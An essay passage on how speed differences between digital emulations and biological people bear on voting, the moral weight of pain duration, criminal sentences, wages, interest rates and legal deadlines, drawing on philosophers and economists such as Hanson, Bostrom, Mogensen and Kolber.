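Posner and Weyl's remedy is quadratic voting, in which n votes on an issue cost n² units, so influence grows with the square root of what a voter pays. A city could similarly give each mind votes in proportion to the square root of its speed. In the example, this restores the biological majority. But the rule also rewards copying, because a kilo-em with 32 votes could split into 1,000 copies at k = 1 and have 1,000 votes for about the same cost. If votes rose faster than speed, several slow copies would gain votes by giving their computing to a single fast one. Only votes in exact proportion to speed remove both the incentive to split and the incentive to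 merge, which is the best argument for Hanson's rule.

The first problem with that rule is measurement. An em could speed up on election day and slow down the day after, so officials would have to add up how long each em had run at each speed, using a trustworthy meter on every computer. They might also have to look inside the minds, since a meter can't distinguish an em that is thinking from one that someone left running in an empty room to collect votes. Hanson himself says the monitoring would be intrusive.

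Money is harder to keep out of elections. If a subjective year of computing costs the same at any speed, weighting votes by subjective time amounts to weighting them by spending on computing. A reply in *Ideas wanted* said this would give more power to the rich. The commenter who had raised the question answered that speed would probably not be the cheapest way to buy influence. That may be true for a rich em who wants more votes, but employers are a greater danger, because a firm that pays for its workers' computing could speed up those who agree with it before an election and slow down the rest.

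Another commenter would fix the total number of votes and have each em split its vote with any copy it makes. An em would then gain no votes by copying itself or speeding up. However, a mind whose ancestors copied themselves often would have almost no vote, even if its opinions had diverged from theirs long ago. Another suggestion was to make copies wait before they can vote, as children do, but at k = 1,000 an em lives through 18 subjective years in less than a week.

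Neither extreme seems likely to win everyone's consent. Biological people would resent falling to 9% of the vote in a city they had founded, and kilo-ems would resent having 0.2% while they lived through nine-tenths of the city's subjective time. A legislature with two chambers, one for each way of counting, would let each side block bad laws. But either side could also block urgent ones, and a month's deadlock would last 83 subjective years for the kilo-ems.

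### Slowness as protection

One argument against speeding up governments is that slow procedures can stop a frightened majority from doing something it will regret. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. If it had run ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Sandberg makes a similar point about nuclear missiles, which take about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington but only five between Islamabad and Delhi.

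These examples show that people need time to think, but fast officials could do the same thinking in less calendar time. At k = 1,000, advisers could hold 13 subjective days of discussion in 19 minutes, and a legislature could debate a bill for ten subjective years in less than four days. If deliberation were the only purpose of delay, fast legislatures could deliberate for more subjective time than any human parliament and still act sooner.

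Delay also lets other people find out what the government is doing. A fast legislature could debate a bill thoroughly and pass it within four days, but most biological citizens would not have heard of it by then, let alone organized against it. Evidence about harvests, schools or human health also takes calendar time to gather. Laws therefore need a waiting period measured in slow people's time if they affect slow people, but not if they concern a fast community's internal affairs.

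Many laws would affect both fast and slow minds. A fast council might need to stop a fraud at once, even if this froze slow investors' savings. The usual compromise is an emergency order that lapses unless the full legislature confirms it. Under a 30-day limit, the investors would regain their money or get a vote within a month, but the kilo-ems would live under the order for 82 subjective years. It may be better to let the fast council act alone only when the government can undo the decision. Sandberg notes that acting early can use up options that people would later have valued, since they will usually know more by then. A fast council could freeze the savings immediately and return them later if it was wrong, but it should have to wait for the slow voters before spending them.

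## Whose clock measures the length of an experience

A city that gives a kilo-em 1,000 votes counts one of its years as 1,000 years of life. Ethics raises the same question about pain and pleasure. Suppose an emulation at k = 1,000 and a person both have a headache of the same intensity from noon until one o'clock. If subjective time measures how long a pain lasts, the emulation has had a headache for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the clock does, both headaches lasted an hour. (The question arises only if emulations are conscious, which most of the philosophers in this debate assume for the sake of argument.)

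### The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that where the length of an experience matters in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They call this the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. Subjective duration here depends on how fast a mind carries out its basic operations, not on how long the time seems. A stimulant can make thoughts race and an afternoon seem long, but the brain probably still carries out its basic operations at about the usual rate, whereas an emulation on a faster computer carries out all of them sooner. If the principle is right, a doctor who keeps an emulation in pain waiting for one minute at k = 1,000 prolongs its pain by nearly 17 hours.

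Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the principle without arguing for it. *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a post on the blog Vacchablogga, gives a short argument for it. How bad a pain is in itself depends only on what it is like to have it. An emulation that goes through an hour's worth of brain activity has the same experience whether this takes an hour or 3.6 seconds, so the pain is equally bad either way. An hour of pain at k = 1,000 contains 1,000 of those 3.6-second episodes, so it should count as 1,000 hours.

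Some thought experiments also suggest that the length of an experience depends on more than clock time. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, supposes that you must spend an hour in constant pain, and can have your brain run at its normal speed or twice as fast. He thinks common sense clearly favors the normal speed. Kalish, in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, borrows a scene from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade and learn that your whole life so far was a game that took a few minutes. In another version, you played for only a few minutes and the machine gave you false memories of the rest. Both versions take the same clock time and leave you with the same memories, but most people would feel that they had lived a life only in the first.

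### Fast minds and total welfare

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) applies the principle to the distribution of resources. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a person does from the same resources, and speed is one of several ways to become one. At an illustrative price of $1,000 per subjective year, an emulation with $1 million could live 1,000 subjective years within one calendar year, whereas even a rich person can't buy 1,000 more years of life. They conclude that digital minds could have much stronger claims to scarce resources than people do.

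Speed adds less to total welfare than this suggests, because the same $1 million would run 1,000 emulations at k = 1 for a year each. Speed has a special advantage only if what matters is benefiting minds that already exist, because it gives the extra years to an existing mind instead of new ones. Shulman and Bostrom make this point themselves.

Measuring welfare by clock time would reverse the economics. A happy year at k = 0.001 would count as much as a happy year at k = 1, but would cost about $1 instead of $1,000. Anyone who wanted the most happiness for their money would run contented minds as slowly as possible. At a millionth of human speed, each mind would have about half a minute of thought per year. This conclusion is hard to accept, and anyone who defends measuring by clock time has to address it.

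### Faster thoughts

Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that how long a pain feels makes no difference in itself to how bad it is. He starts by separating judged duration from felt duration. Someone who has a six-minute pain but believes it lasted five minutes is no better off for the mistake. If subjective duration matters, it must be part of the experience, not a belief about it. There is some evidence that felt and judged duration differ. For sounds of up to half a minute, people's sense of how fast time was passing was unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted.

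Felt duration is hard to apply to a fast emulation, because an ordinary day would feel neither fast nor slow to it. Mogensen addresses this by identifying what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, then asking whether that feature could normally differ in another kind of mind.

One candidate is the speed of thought compared with outside events. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use it to explain why time seems to slow down in accidents. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Most people in the same set of interviews said their thoughts had sped up. Von Baer's three thoughts during his fall from a cab would be a mild example. Perception, however, does not seem to speed up. In an experiment that both Mogensen and Lee discuss, volunteers in free fall looked at a display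 that alternated slightly too fast to read. They could read it no better than on the ground, although they later overestimated how long they had fallen.

Mogensen finds it implausible that faster thinking in itself makes a pain worse. If a tooth aches for a minute, it hardly seems to matter whether the person has ten thoughts in that minute or a hundred. Thoughts of dread could make the ache worse, but they would do so by making it more intense. He adds that thought has no natural unit, so comparing amounts of thought in very different minds may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

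The toothache example is less convincing for emulations. When a person's thoughts race, the brain activity behind the pain presumably continues at its usual speed. In an emulation at k = 1,000, that activity also runs a thousand times faster. Kalish raises a related objection: people asked to imagine faster thinking picture a racing mind, but the relevant change would make the whole world appear in slow motion.

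### Frames of experience

The other candidate goes back to von Baer's idea that experience comes in moments. In the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme's modern version, consciousness is a series of separate frames, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills.

Mogensen describes some evidence for frames. Wheels can seem to turn backward on film because the camera takes separate pictures, and a spinning disk can seem to do the same even in steady light. In another experiment, people watched a stream of vertical lines with small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts canceled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two combined, although the third came just 160 milliseconds after the second. This suggests that the brain processes what it sees in batches. At least one review found such evidence unpersuasive.

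Even if experience comes in frames, it isn't obvious why having more of them per second should make a pain worse. If each frame of pain were one unit of pain, a mind whose experience flowed without breaks would have no units, or only one, and eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than a second.

Mogensen considers two better answers. One is that finer frames might reveal peaks of pain that coarser ones average out. Suppose that the badness of a pain rises with the square of its intensity. A pain that alternates between intensities of 2 and 8 has an average badness of 34, while a steady pain of 5 has a badness of 25. A mind that felt the peaks would be worse off than one that felt only the average. But this gives no reason to think that a steady pain is worse when felt in finer frames.

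The other answer is that there might be gaps between frames. Suppose each percept, or burst of experience, lasts x milliseconds, and a gap of y milliseconds without any experience follows it. Pain then fills a fraction x/(x + y) of the time. If the frames come faster because the gaps shrink, pain fills more of the time, but it can't fill more than all of it. The pain can therefore grow at most by a factor of

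(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

If bursts of consciousness and the gaps between them both last 50 milliseconds, a pain can become at most twice as bad. For it to become a thousand times worse, people would have to be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives. Nobody knows how long the bursts and gaps last, or whether there are gaps at all. If there are, the pain gets worse because it fills more clock time, so this answer supports measuring by the clock.

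The formula assumes the bursts stay the same length. In an emulation that speeds up as a whole, bursts and gaps would shrink together, and pain would fill the same share of each hour as before. The limit disappears if frames have no length, because then any number of them fit into a second. Kalish credits this suggestion to Michael St. Jules but thinks it unlikely.

Kalish also doubts that frame rate could be felt duration. If the frames sped up but the mental processes behind a conversation did not, a person would finish experiencing the conversation before it had taken place. More frames without faster processing would only give a sharper picture. This seems right, and it means that animals with sharp vision need not experience a day as longer.

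### Flickering lights and fast animals

Animals are the best available evidence on whether minds already differ in subjective speed. In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, Jason Schukraft estimated a chance of about 70% that species differ in morally relevant ways, meaning that some animals' experience runs at least twice as fast as others' for at least half of their waking lives. He thought that songbirds and honeybees might have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as people, and that all animals fall within a factor of 100, with people near the middle. An emulation at k = 1,000 would be far outside that range.

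Much of the evidence comes from flickering lights. The critical flicker-fusion frequency is the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady, about 60 flashes a second for people. Mogensen gives 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and 200 to 350 for honeybees and dragonflies. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* covers more than 70 species, with values from about 7 to about 200. If these rates measured subjective speed, the flycatcher would have a k of about 2.4.

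Flicker thresholds probably don't measure subjective time directly. Dim light lowers a person's flicker threshold but doesn't seem to change how fast time passes for them. Animals that are active at night or rely on smell may have slow vision and quick minds. A tsetse fly may have fast vision and a slow mind, because fast vision can trigger reflexes without any conscious decision. A ground squirrel that has to choose between several alarm calls has more use for extra time to think. Schukraft estimates only about a 40% chance that flicker thresholds roughly track subjective time, even under ideal conditions. Haarlem found that thresholds also vary substantially among healthy people, though each person's stays stable, and few would conclude from this that some people experience more time per hour than others.

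Other measures suggest smaller differences. In the forum discussion *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) cites a theoretical model in which a mouse's neurons fire on average 3.7 times as often as a person's. Schukraft notes that only a few studies have directly investigated differences in subjective time among people, and none have in other animals.

In giving his 70% estimate, Schukraft assumes that a difference in speed would matter morally. He argues that an electric shock matters because of how intense it feels, not how strong the current is, and that the same should hold for duration. But the counterpart of the current's strength is how long the current flows. Everyone can agree that a burn lasts as long as it hurts, even if the hand touched the stove for only a second. This leaves open whether to measure the pain's duration in clock time or subjective time.

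### One life at several speeds

Many people find the most convincing case for subjective time in the example of the same life simulated at different speeds. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record everything in the nervous system of a woman called Simone from birth to death. People later use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, sometimes in less than an hour and sometimes over decades. Every copy has the same experiences in the same order, so it seems that their lives must all feel equally good or bad overall. Mogensen rejects two arguments for this conclusion.

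One argument is that when a fast and a slow copy of a mind live the same life, the two lives are equal because nobody living them could tell them apart. But comparing the lives requires deciding which moments to pair. Half an hour after the start, the fast copy may be middle-aged while the slow one is a newborn, and they could easily tell those experiences apart. Pairing moments by stage of life removes the difference, but it already assumes that subjective time is the right measure.

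Mogensen argues against the view that two pains are equally bad if there is *some* way of pairing their moments so that no pair differs. The counterexample is a mind that remembers only the last few milliseconds and feels a perfectly steady pain, in one case for one second and in the other for two. If each moment t of the shorter pain is paired with moment 2t of the longer one, no pair differs in any way. Yet two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

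The example defeats the argument as stated, but the argument can be repaired. If the mind runs at the same speed both times, the two-second pain involves twice as much brain activity as the one-second pain, whereas Simone's copies all go through the same activity. A defender of subjective time can therefore require equal experiences to match event for event, not just moment for moment. If the two-second pain were the one-second pain run at half speed, it would no longer be obviously worse. Mogensen could object that nobody feels the underlying events, but the same objection applies to clock time.

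The other argument is that every copy performs the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, specifies the order of the steps but not how long each one takes. Tomasik therefore holds that if happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however quickly they run. Mogensen replies that experience takes place in time, so a model that leaves time out is incomplete and can't be used to prove that time is irrelevant. He is right, but the model's incompleteness doesn't show that slower steps contain more happiness.

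A stronger version of the objection uses brains instead of computers. Two physically identical brains go through the same events, but one does so twice as fast, with signals that travel at twice the speed and neurons that wait half as long between firings. It is hard to see why the slower brain should suffer more when every event in it has an exact counterpart in the other. Mogensen's reply still has some force, because calling them "the same events" leaves out how long they last. But anyone who measures experience by clock time now has to explain why making the events last longer would add to the pain.

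Kalish thinks that the clock misleads us about amounts. If two brains each process a million molecules of a hormone, nobody would say that the slower brain processed more because each molecule took longer. Measuring pain by the clock does something similar, since it adds up snapshots taken at a constant rate and so takes more snapshots of each event in the slower brain. Let E(t) be the intensity of a pain at clock time t. The clock gives its total badness as ∫E(t) dt. Kalish's alternative is

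∫E(t) T′(t) dt,

where T′(t) is the rate at which the sufferer's mind advances. For an emulation, that rate is k. Mogensen responded, as Kalish reports, that people may be their feelings more than their thoughts, in which case the speed of thought would be the wrong rate to use. This could matter a great deal for animals, but hardly at all for emulations, whose thoughts and feelings speed up together.

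Lee challenges both measures. He argues that a long experience has no felt length of its own, only the length it seems to have had when someone looks back on it. An unexpected sound can seem to last longer than it did, but a light flickering at the same time doesn't appear to slow down, which suggests that there is no single inner time that stretches. But if Lee is right, five minutes of steady pain also feel no different from fifteen, since they match moment for moment. He accepts this and admits that it makes amounts of pain hard to define. Most people would doubt the theory before they believed that fifteen minutes of pain are no worse than five.

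### Paused and slowed minds

The two measures give different lengths for fast and slow headaches but can agree about pauses.

| An emulation's headache | By subjective time | By the clock |
|---|---|---|
| One hour at k = 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |
| One hour at k = 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1,000 hours at k = 0.001 | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |
| One hour at k = 1, with a year's pause in the middle | 1 hour | 1 hour |

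People who measure an experience by external clock time can say that a paused emulation isn't in pain, because nothing happens in it. Very slow emulations are a harder case for them. At a millionth of human speed, an emulation gets through 3.6 milliseconds' worth of brain activity in an hour, less time than a signal needs to cross the brain. On their view, an emulation in pain at that speed is in pain for the full hour, but if it stopped completely, it would be in no pain at all.

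Ordinary computers make this problem worse. A computer that can run an emulation at 1,000 times the speed of a biological brain (k = 1,000) can also run it at normal speed (k = 1) by simulating each millisecond of brain activity in one microsecond and then pausing for 999 microseconds. If an emulation feels nothing during a year's pause, it presumably feels nothing during these short ones. In that case, an emulation running at k = 1 in constant pain would feel it for only 3.6 seconds of each hour.

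These pauses are like the gaps in Mogensen's formula, with x = 1 and y = 999, so the limit is 1,000. On this computer, an hour at k = 1,000 contains a thousand times as much pain as an hour at k = 1, even when measured by the clock. A computer a thousand times slower could also run the emulation at k = 1, but it would never have to wait, so the whole hour would count. Measuring by the clock therefore makes the badness of the pain depend on whether the processor is slow or idle, a difference the emulation could never notice. We could avoid this by saying that experience continues through the waits, as a screen holds its picture until the next refresh, but then a year's pause in the middle of a headache would be a year of pain. This seems a strong reason to prefer subjective time for emulations on ordinary computers.

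Someone who remains unsure can't simply average the two measures, because the result depends on whether both are assumed to assign the same value to a person's hour of pain or to the emulation's, and neither choice is obviously better. Suppose they give subjective time a 10% chance of being right. If both measures assign the same value to the person's hour, the emulation's hour at k = 1,000 counts on average as about 101 human hours. If both instead assign the same value to the emulation's hour, it counts as only 1.1 human hours.

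Some decisions are easier because changing the emulation's speed shortens its pain by one measure without lengthening it by the other. If an emulation will be in pain until help arrives in an hour, slowing it to k = 0.001 cuts the pain to 3.6 seconds of subjective time, and it still lasts an hour by the clock. If the pain comes from a repair that takes one subjective hour, running the emulation at k = 1,000 cuts the pain to 3.6 seconds by the clock, and it still lasts an hour in subjective time. Pausing an emulation while it waits for help would be best, since it would then have no pain by either measure.

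## Sentences, wages, interest and deadlines under two clocks

Laws and contracts set many lengths of time, and nobody has had to specify whose time applies because all people think at about the same speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an uploaded mind sentenced to four years in prison should serve four calendar years or four subjective years. At k = 1,000, the first sentence would last 4,000 subjective years, and the second would end in about 35 hours. The right clock depends on the purpose of the sentence. Wages, loans and deadlines raise the same problem.

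### Prison

In the blog post *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache asks whether technology could make punishments for the worst crimes more severe. Her example is the murder of four-year-old Daniel Pelka, whose mother and stepfather received life sentences with a minimum of 30 years. If the state could upload such a criminal and run the upload at a million times human speed, the upload would serve 1,000 years in under nine hours. This would cost much less than keeping a criminal alive that long. Roache later added that she does not advocate such punishments. She also doubts that anyone will ever show that the upload is the criminal and not a copy, though this doubt would not arise if the offender were already an emulation.

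One commenter objected that centuries of deliberate misery would be torture. Another pointed out that a state wanting criminals to suffer as much as their victims could already use whips and racks. Britain doesn't use them, on the principle that the state should not inflict so much suffering on anyone, and the same principle rules out inflicting it by computer.

In *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* (The Long and Short), Roache recommends deciding the aims of punishment first and then looking for technology that serves them. The table shows what a ten-year sentence could mean for a kilo-em whose friends also run at k = 1,000.

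| How the kilo-em serves the sentence | Time it lives through | Time its friends live through | Calendar time away from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten calendar years at k = 1,000 | 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 10 years |
| Ten subjective years at k = 1,000 | 10 years | 10 years | 3.7 days |
| Ten subjective years at k = 1,000,000 | 10 years | 3.7 days | 5 minutes |
| Ten subjective years at k = 1 | 10 years | 10,000 years | 10 years |
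| Ten calendar years on pause | None | 10,000 years | 10 years |

Retributivists believe that offenders deserve to suffer, or to lose something, in proportion to their crimes. Kolber (2009), in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, imagines two offenders who commit the same crime and spend four years in identical prisons. One lives in constant fear, while the other finds prison merely unpleasant. Kolber argues that their punishments are equal in length but not in severity, and that a theory that ignores the difference can't justify the extra distress. He does not conclude that sensitive offenders should get shorter sentences, because there may be good practical reasons for equal ones.

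Critics think Kolber gives experience too much weight. In *Bentham on Stilts*, Markel and Flanders (2010) accept that prisoners experience punishment differently but deny that these differences are critical to justifying retributive punishment. Simons (2009) also rejects Kolber's account in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*.

Their dispute matters less for fast minds, because a court can read a speed ratio from a meter, unlike a feeling. Someone who sees prison as lost liberty rather than suffering still has to count what the prisoner could have done outside, and in ten calendar years a kilo-em could have had a hundred careers of 100 subjective years each. Both views therefore favor measuring retributive sentences in subjective time, unless one measures suffering in calendar time, as Mogensen's arguments might suggest.

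A sentence in calendar years, unlike one in subjective years, could also become longer for the prisoner by accident. Suppose that halfway through a ten-year term, the prison replaces its computers and the prisoner's speed doubles from k = 1,000 to k = 2,000. The remaining five years now contain 10,000 subjective years instead of 5,000. As Kolber argues in *Unintentional Punishment*, the state may have to make up for hardship it did not intend by reducing the punishment it does intend.

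Deterrence depends on how bad potential offenders expect the punishment to be, which also favors measuring sentences in subjective time. But Kolber cites growing evidence that longer sentences deter only a little more than shorter ones, so 10,000 subjective years would not deter a thousand times as well as ten. Offenders may also fear what they will miss. A kilo-em that serves ten subjective years at k = 1,000,000 comes home after 3.7 days of its friends' time, perhaps to the same job. It has suffered as much as one that serves ten subjective years at k = 1,000 but has lost less, so the faster sentence may deter less.

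A sentence meant to reform a prisoner does not need a fixed length. Follis, in *Happiness and Abolitionism*, quotes the philosopher Michel Foucault's view that a penalty's length should depend on the useful change in the prisoner, not the seriousness of the offense. The calendar time this change takes depends on the teacher's speed. For a prisoner at k = 1,000, a 200-hour course takes 12 calendar minutes if the teacher runs at the same speed. With a biological teacher, it takes 200 calendar hours, or about 23 subjective years for the prisoner.

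Protecting the public is different because it depends on how much time passes for the public. According to the Howard League's *Sentencing inflation* (2024), a judicial critique of longer sentences, extra years serve only to punish and, in some cases, to protect the public. Ten subjective years at k = 1,000 would protect biological people for less than four days. A kilo-em that would rob one person per subjective year if free could rob a thousand per calendar year, so the slow public has even more reason to want it kept away from them.

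Pausing an em for ten calendar years would protect the public for that time and would cost one cent, if storing a mind costs a tenth of a cent a year. But Kolber says that confining a prisoner in a coma is not retributive punishment, and a pause seems no different. A pause would not reform anyone either. Hanson expects ems to commit fewer crimes as they get older, but an em doesn't age while it is paused.

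A prisoner slowed to k = 1 spends ten years in prison by both clocks. Less obviously, it is also exiled, because its friends will have retired thousands of subjective years before its release. Kolber measures a punishment by comparing the prisoner's life with the life it would otherwise have had, so this exile counts as part of the punishment. A milder solution is to split the sentence. The kilo-em could serve ten subjective years and then go home, but be banned from dealing with slow people until ten calendar years had passed.

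### Wages and working hours

An em pays rent for its hardware by the calendar hour but sells its thought by the subjective hour. Hanson expects competition among copies to push almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware. In a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he says wages will barely cover the cost of existing. The table shows the break-even earnings of an em that works 12 hours of each subjective day, assuming that computing at human speed costs $1,000 a year.

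| Speed ratio k | Rent per calendar hour | Subjective hours of work per calendar day | Pay needed per calendar day | Pay needed per subjective hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.11 | 12 | $2.74 | $0.23 |
| 1,000 | $114 | 12,000 | $2,740 | $0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | $114,000 | 12 million | $2.74 million | $0.23 |

A faster em earns far more per day but no more per hour of thought. Suppose a client needs 12,000 hours of translation by tomorrow. One em at k = 1,000 can do it, and so can a thousand at k = 1. If the fast em charges 50 cents per hour of thought and the slow ones charge 23 cents, the client hires the slow ones. A client who wants a single translator might pay extra for speed, but other ems would then move to faster hardware, and the extra pay would disappear unless the speed was so high that the hardware cost more per thought.

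Waiting time needs its own rule. An em that stays on call at k = 1,000 for an eight-hour shift pays $912 in rent, even if nobody calls. An employer that had to pay for every subjective hour on call would have good reason to slow or pause the em between calls.

A minimum wage of $15 per calendar hour would not help a kilo-em, because it comes to 1.5 cents per subjective hour, much less than the rent. But it would raise the price of slow workers and push employers toward ems faster than about k = 66, which already need more than $15 per calendar hour. A minimum of $15 per *subjective* hour would be about 66 times what any em needs, and would destroy most of the jobs in Hanson's scenario. A minimum of 30 cents per subjective hour would keep ems from working at a loss without affecting human wages.

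Limits on working hours protect workers from exhaustion, so they also have to be measured in subjective time. If a kilo-em works 12 hours of each subjective day, a limit of 48 hours per calendar week would let it work for 11 subjective years before getting eight years off. A limit of 48 hours per subjective week would reset every ten calendar minutes. Neither limit would do much to protect spurs, the short-lived copies that Hanson expects to do most of the work, because many would work for an hour or so and then end.

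A common day of rest is also meant to let people take the same day off, so it has to follow the calendar. Kilo-ems who kept it with biological friends would be off work for 2.7 subjective years at a time.

### Interest and loans

A yearly return of r becomes

(1 + r)^(1/k) − 1

per subjective year. At k = 1,000, a real return of 3% (after inflation) becomes about 0.003%. A person who invests $1,000 at this rate for 50 years ends up with $4,384. A kilo-em who invests it for 50 subjective years ends up with $1,001.48, because only 18 days have passed.

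| Speed ratio k | Return per subjective year at 3% a year | Subjective years to double | Return per subjective year if money doubles monthly | Subjective years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 23 | about 410,000% | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 2,345 | 8.7% | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 23,450 | 0.84% | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003% | 23 million | 0.0008% | 83,000 |

The right half of the table assumes that returns match Hanson's forecast of an em economy that doubles every month. Even then, a kilo-em would have to wait 83 subjective years for its money to double. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson rounds this to a century, about the length of a career. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), calls monthly doubling an extraordinary claim and says Hanson doesn't have the evidence it requires. If growth instead stays closer to today's rate, saving will be almost pointless for a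 fast mind that can't wait thousands of subjective years.

Ignoring default risk, borrowing looks much better. At 3% a year, a kilo-em can borrow $1,000 for a subjective year and pay three cents in interest. But lenders would also charge for default risk, much of which builds up in subjective time, as the borrower changes jobs or makes bad decisions. If the chance of default were 2% per subjective year, the lender would need at least $20 in interest for a loan lasting less than nine calendar hours. A legal cap of 36% interest per calendar year would allow only 31 cents, so it would prevent nearly all such loans.

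Changes in the borrower's society also put longer loans at risk. In the forum discussion *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, one commenter argues that if ems live 500 years in a month, an investor who cashes out after two weeks is relying on a promise that is, for the ems, older than the United States. Another replies that taking savers' money requires a coalition that agrees on whom to rob, and that workers today don't band together to rob the retired.

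A 30-year mortgage would last 30,000 subjective years at k = 1,000, so no single em could stay employed long enough to repay it. Hanson expects loans to go to *clans*, each made up of all the copies of one original human, because a clan can outlive its members' careers. He also expects buildings and equipment to be less durable in a fast-growing economy. Leases would probably get shorter too, because if the economy doubled monthly, a rent that seemed fair at the start of a one-year lease would be tiny by the end.

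### Are fast minds less patient?

People disagree about whether fast minds would care less about the future. On one view, a kilo-em should care about an event 36.5 days away as little as a person cares about one a century away, because each would experience a century of thought before the event. The opposing view is that patience depends on how long a mind expects to live and how far ahead it can predict.

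Both views may be partly right, because people discount the future for several reasons. Let δ be a mind's pure impatience per subjective year, and h the yearly risk that a fire, a war or some other outside event destroys the mind or its savings. Its discount rate per calendar year is then roughly

h + kδ.

A mind's speed, k, multiplies its impatience, δ, but not the outside risk, h. If δ and h are both 1%, the rate is 2% a year at k = 1, 1,001% at k = 1,000, and just over 1% for a slow retiree at k = 0.001.

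There is a little evidence that impatience depends on subjective time. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2* describes a proposal that people discount the future unevenly because they don't perceive time as the calendar measures it. However, this proposal concerns how long a future delay seems, not how much thinking will fit into it.

If returns are 3% a year, a kilo-em will save for the future only if its impatience is below 0.003% per subjective year. If investments double every month, the threshold is 0.84%. Few people are patient enough for the first threshold, but some might be for the second. Slow minds would probably do most of the lending and fast minds most of the borrowing.

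Interest rates wouldn't necessarily rise to match the impatience of the fastest minds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain that real interest rates rise when people discount the future more, face a higher risk of death or expect faster growth, since all three make them less willing to save. But a fast mind that wanted to save could pause itself for a month and wake up with its money doubled. If slow or paused minds owned enough wealth, their patience would hold rates down.

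### Deadlines, patents and ages

Many other legal periods would also need a clock, and a simple test can help choose it. A rule that protects an experience or an effort should run on the subjective time of the mind concerned, while one that coordinates that mind with others should run on the calendar, which everyone shares. The lengths in the table are typical or illustrative.

| Rule | Length | Subjective length at k = 1,000 if it runs on the calendar | Calendar length if it runs on subjective time |
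|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a lawsuit | 6 years | 6,000 years | 2.2 days |
| Patent | 20 years | 20,000 years | 7.3 days |
| Copyright after the author's death | 70 years | 70,000 years | 26 days |
| Age of majority | 18 years | 18,000 years | 6.6 days |
| Term of office | 4 years | 4,000 years | 35 hours |

A time limit for lawsuits gives one party time to discover a wrong and lets the other eventually stop worrying about a claim. If a kilo-em cheats a person, a limit measured in the kilo-em's subjective time might expire before the person has opened a bank statement, so the limit should run on the calendar. Under a six-year limit, the kilo-em would have to keep its records for 6,000 subjective years, but storage is cheap. Two kilo-ems could use subjective time between themselves, but they would still need a final calendar deadline, because otherwise a claimant could pause for a century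 and then sue.

The test is harder to apply to patents, because they reward effort, which seems to favor subjective time, but the reward comes from sales, which depend on how quickly customers buy. The term should therefore depend on the market's speed, not the inventor's. A 20-year patent on a drug would be worthless if it ran on a kilo-em inventor's clock, since it would expire after a week, long before any human trial ended. A patent on software for other kilo-ems could repay its inventor within days, and 20 calendar years would then block rivals for 20,000 subjective years.

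Hanson suggests that ems may switch patents from property rules to liability rules. Rivals could then use an invention without permission if they paid for it, instead of waiting for the patent to expire, but someone would have to set a fair price.

Copyright often lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. An em author that retired to a very slow speed could stay alive, and keep its copyright, for as long as someone stored its mind. A fixed term from publication would prevent this. Since a book's readers may run at many different speeds, the term should be measured in calendar time.

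Ages of majority stand in for maturity, which takes experience. A calendar rule would treat an em child raised at k = 1,000 as a minor for 18,000 subjective years, and would treat a baby paused from birth for 18 calendar years as an adult. The law should instead add up all the subjective time in a mind's memory, including the time before it became a separate copy. A copy made this morning from a 40-year-old should therefore count as 40.

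Terms of office protect voters' chance to replace their government, so their length should suit the slowest voters who need to judge it. Since no kilo-em official would last four calendar years, voters could elect a party or a clan for that long and require it to send a new official every week.

### Rights to run

If an em fell behind on the rent for its hardware, the owner could pause it without killing it, much as a landlord evicts a tenant. The em couldn't object to anything that happened while it was paused, and it might wake to find that its friends had retired and its debts had doubled.

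The most generous protection would be a right to a minimum speed. At k = 1, this would cost $1,000 a year per mind, which a rich society might afford for a fixed population. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn that digital minds can copy themselves faster than any economy can grow, so a promise to meet everyone's basic needs conflicts with complete freedom to reproduce. A million copies of one em could claim $1 billion a year. The state would have to limit copying, or require anyone who made a copy to set aside money to run it.

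A much lower minimum speed would be cheap but might be worth very little. Grace points out that at the slowest speeds Hanson considers, an em would skip straight to the next era.

A right to storage would be far cheaper, at $1,000 a year for all million copies. Adding a right to wake at k = 1 for one subjective day each year would cost another $2.74 per mind. The law could also suspend deadlines for any em that others had paused, and require those who paused it to wake it before selling its property or deleting it. An em that chose to pause would need less protection, since it could first appoint someone to act for it.

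## Conversation, friendship and family between different speeds

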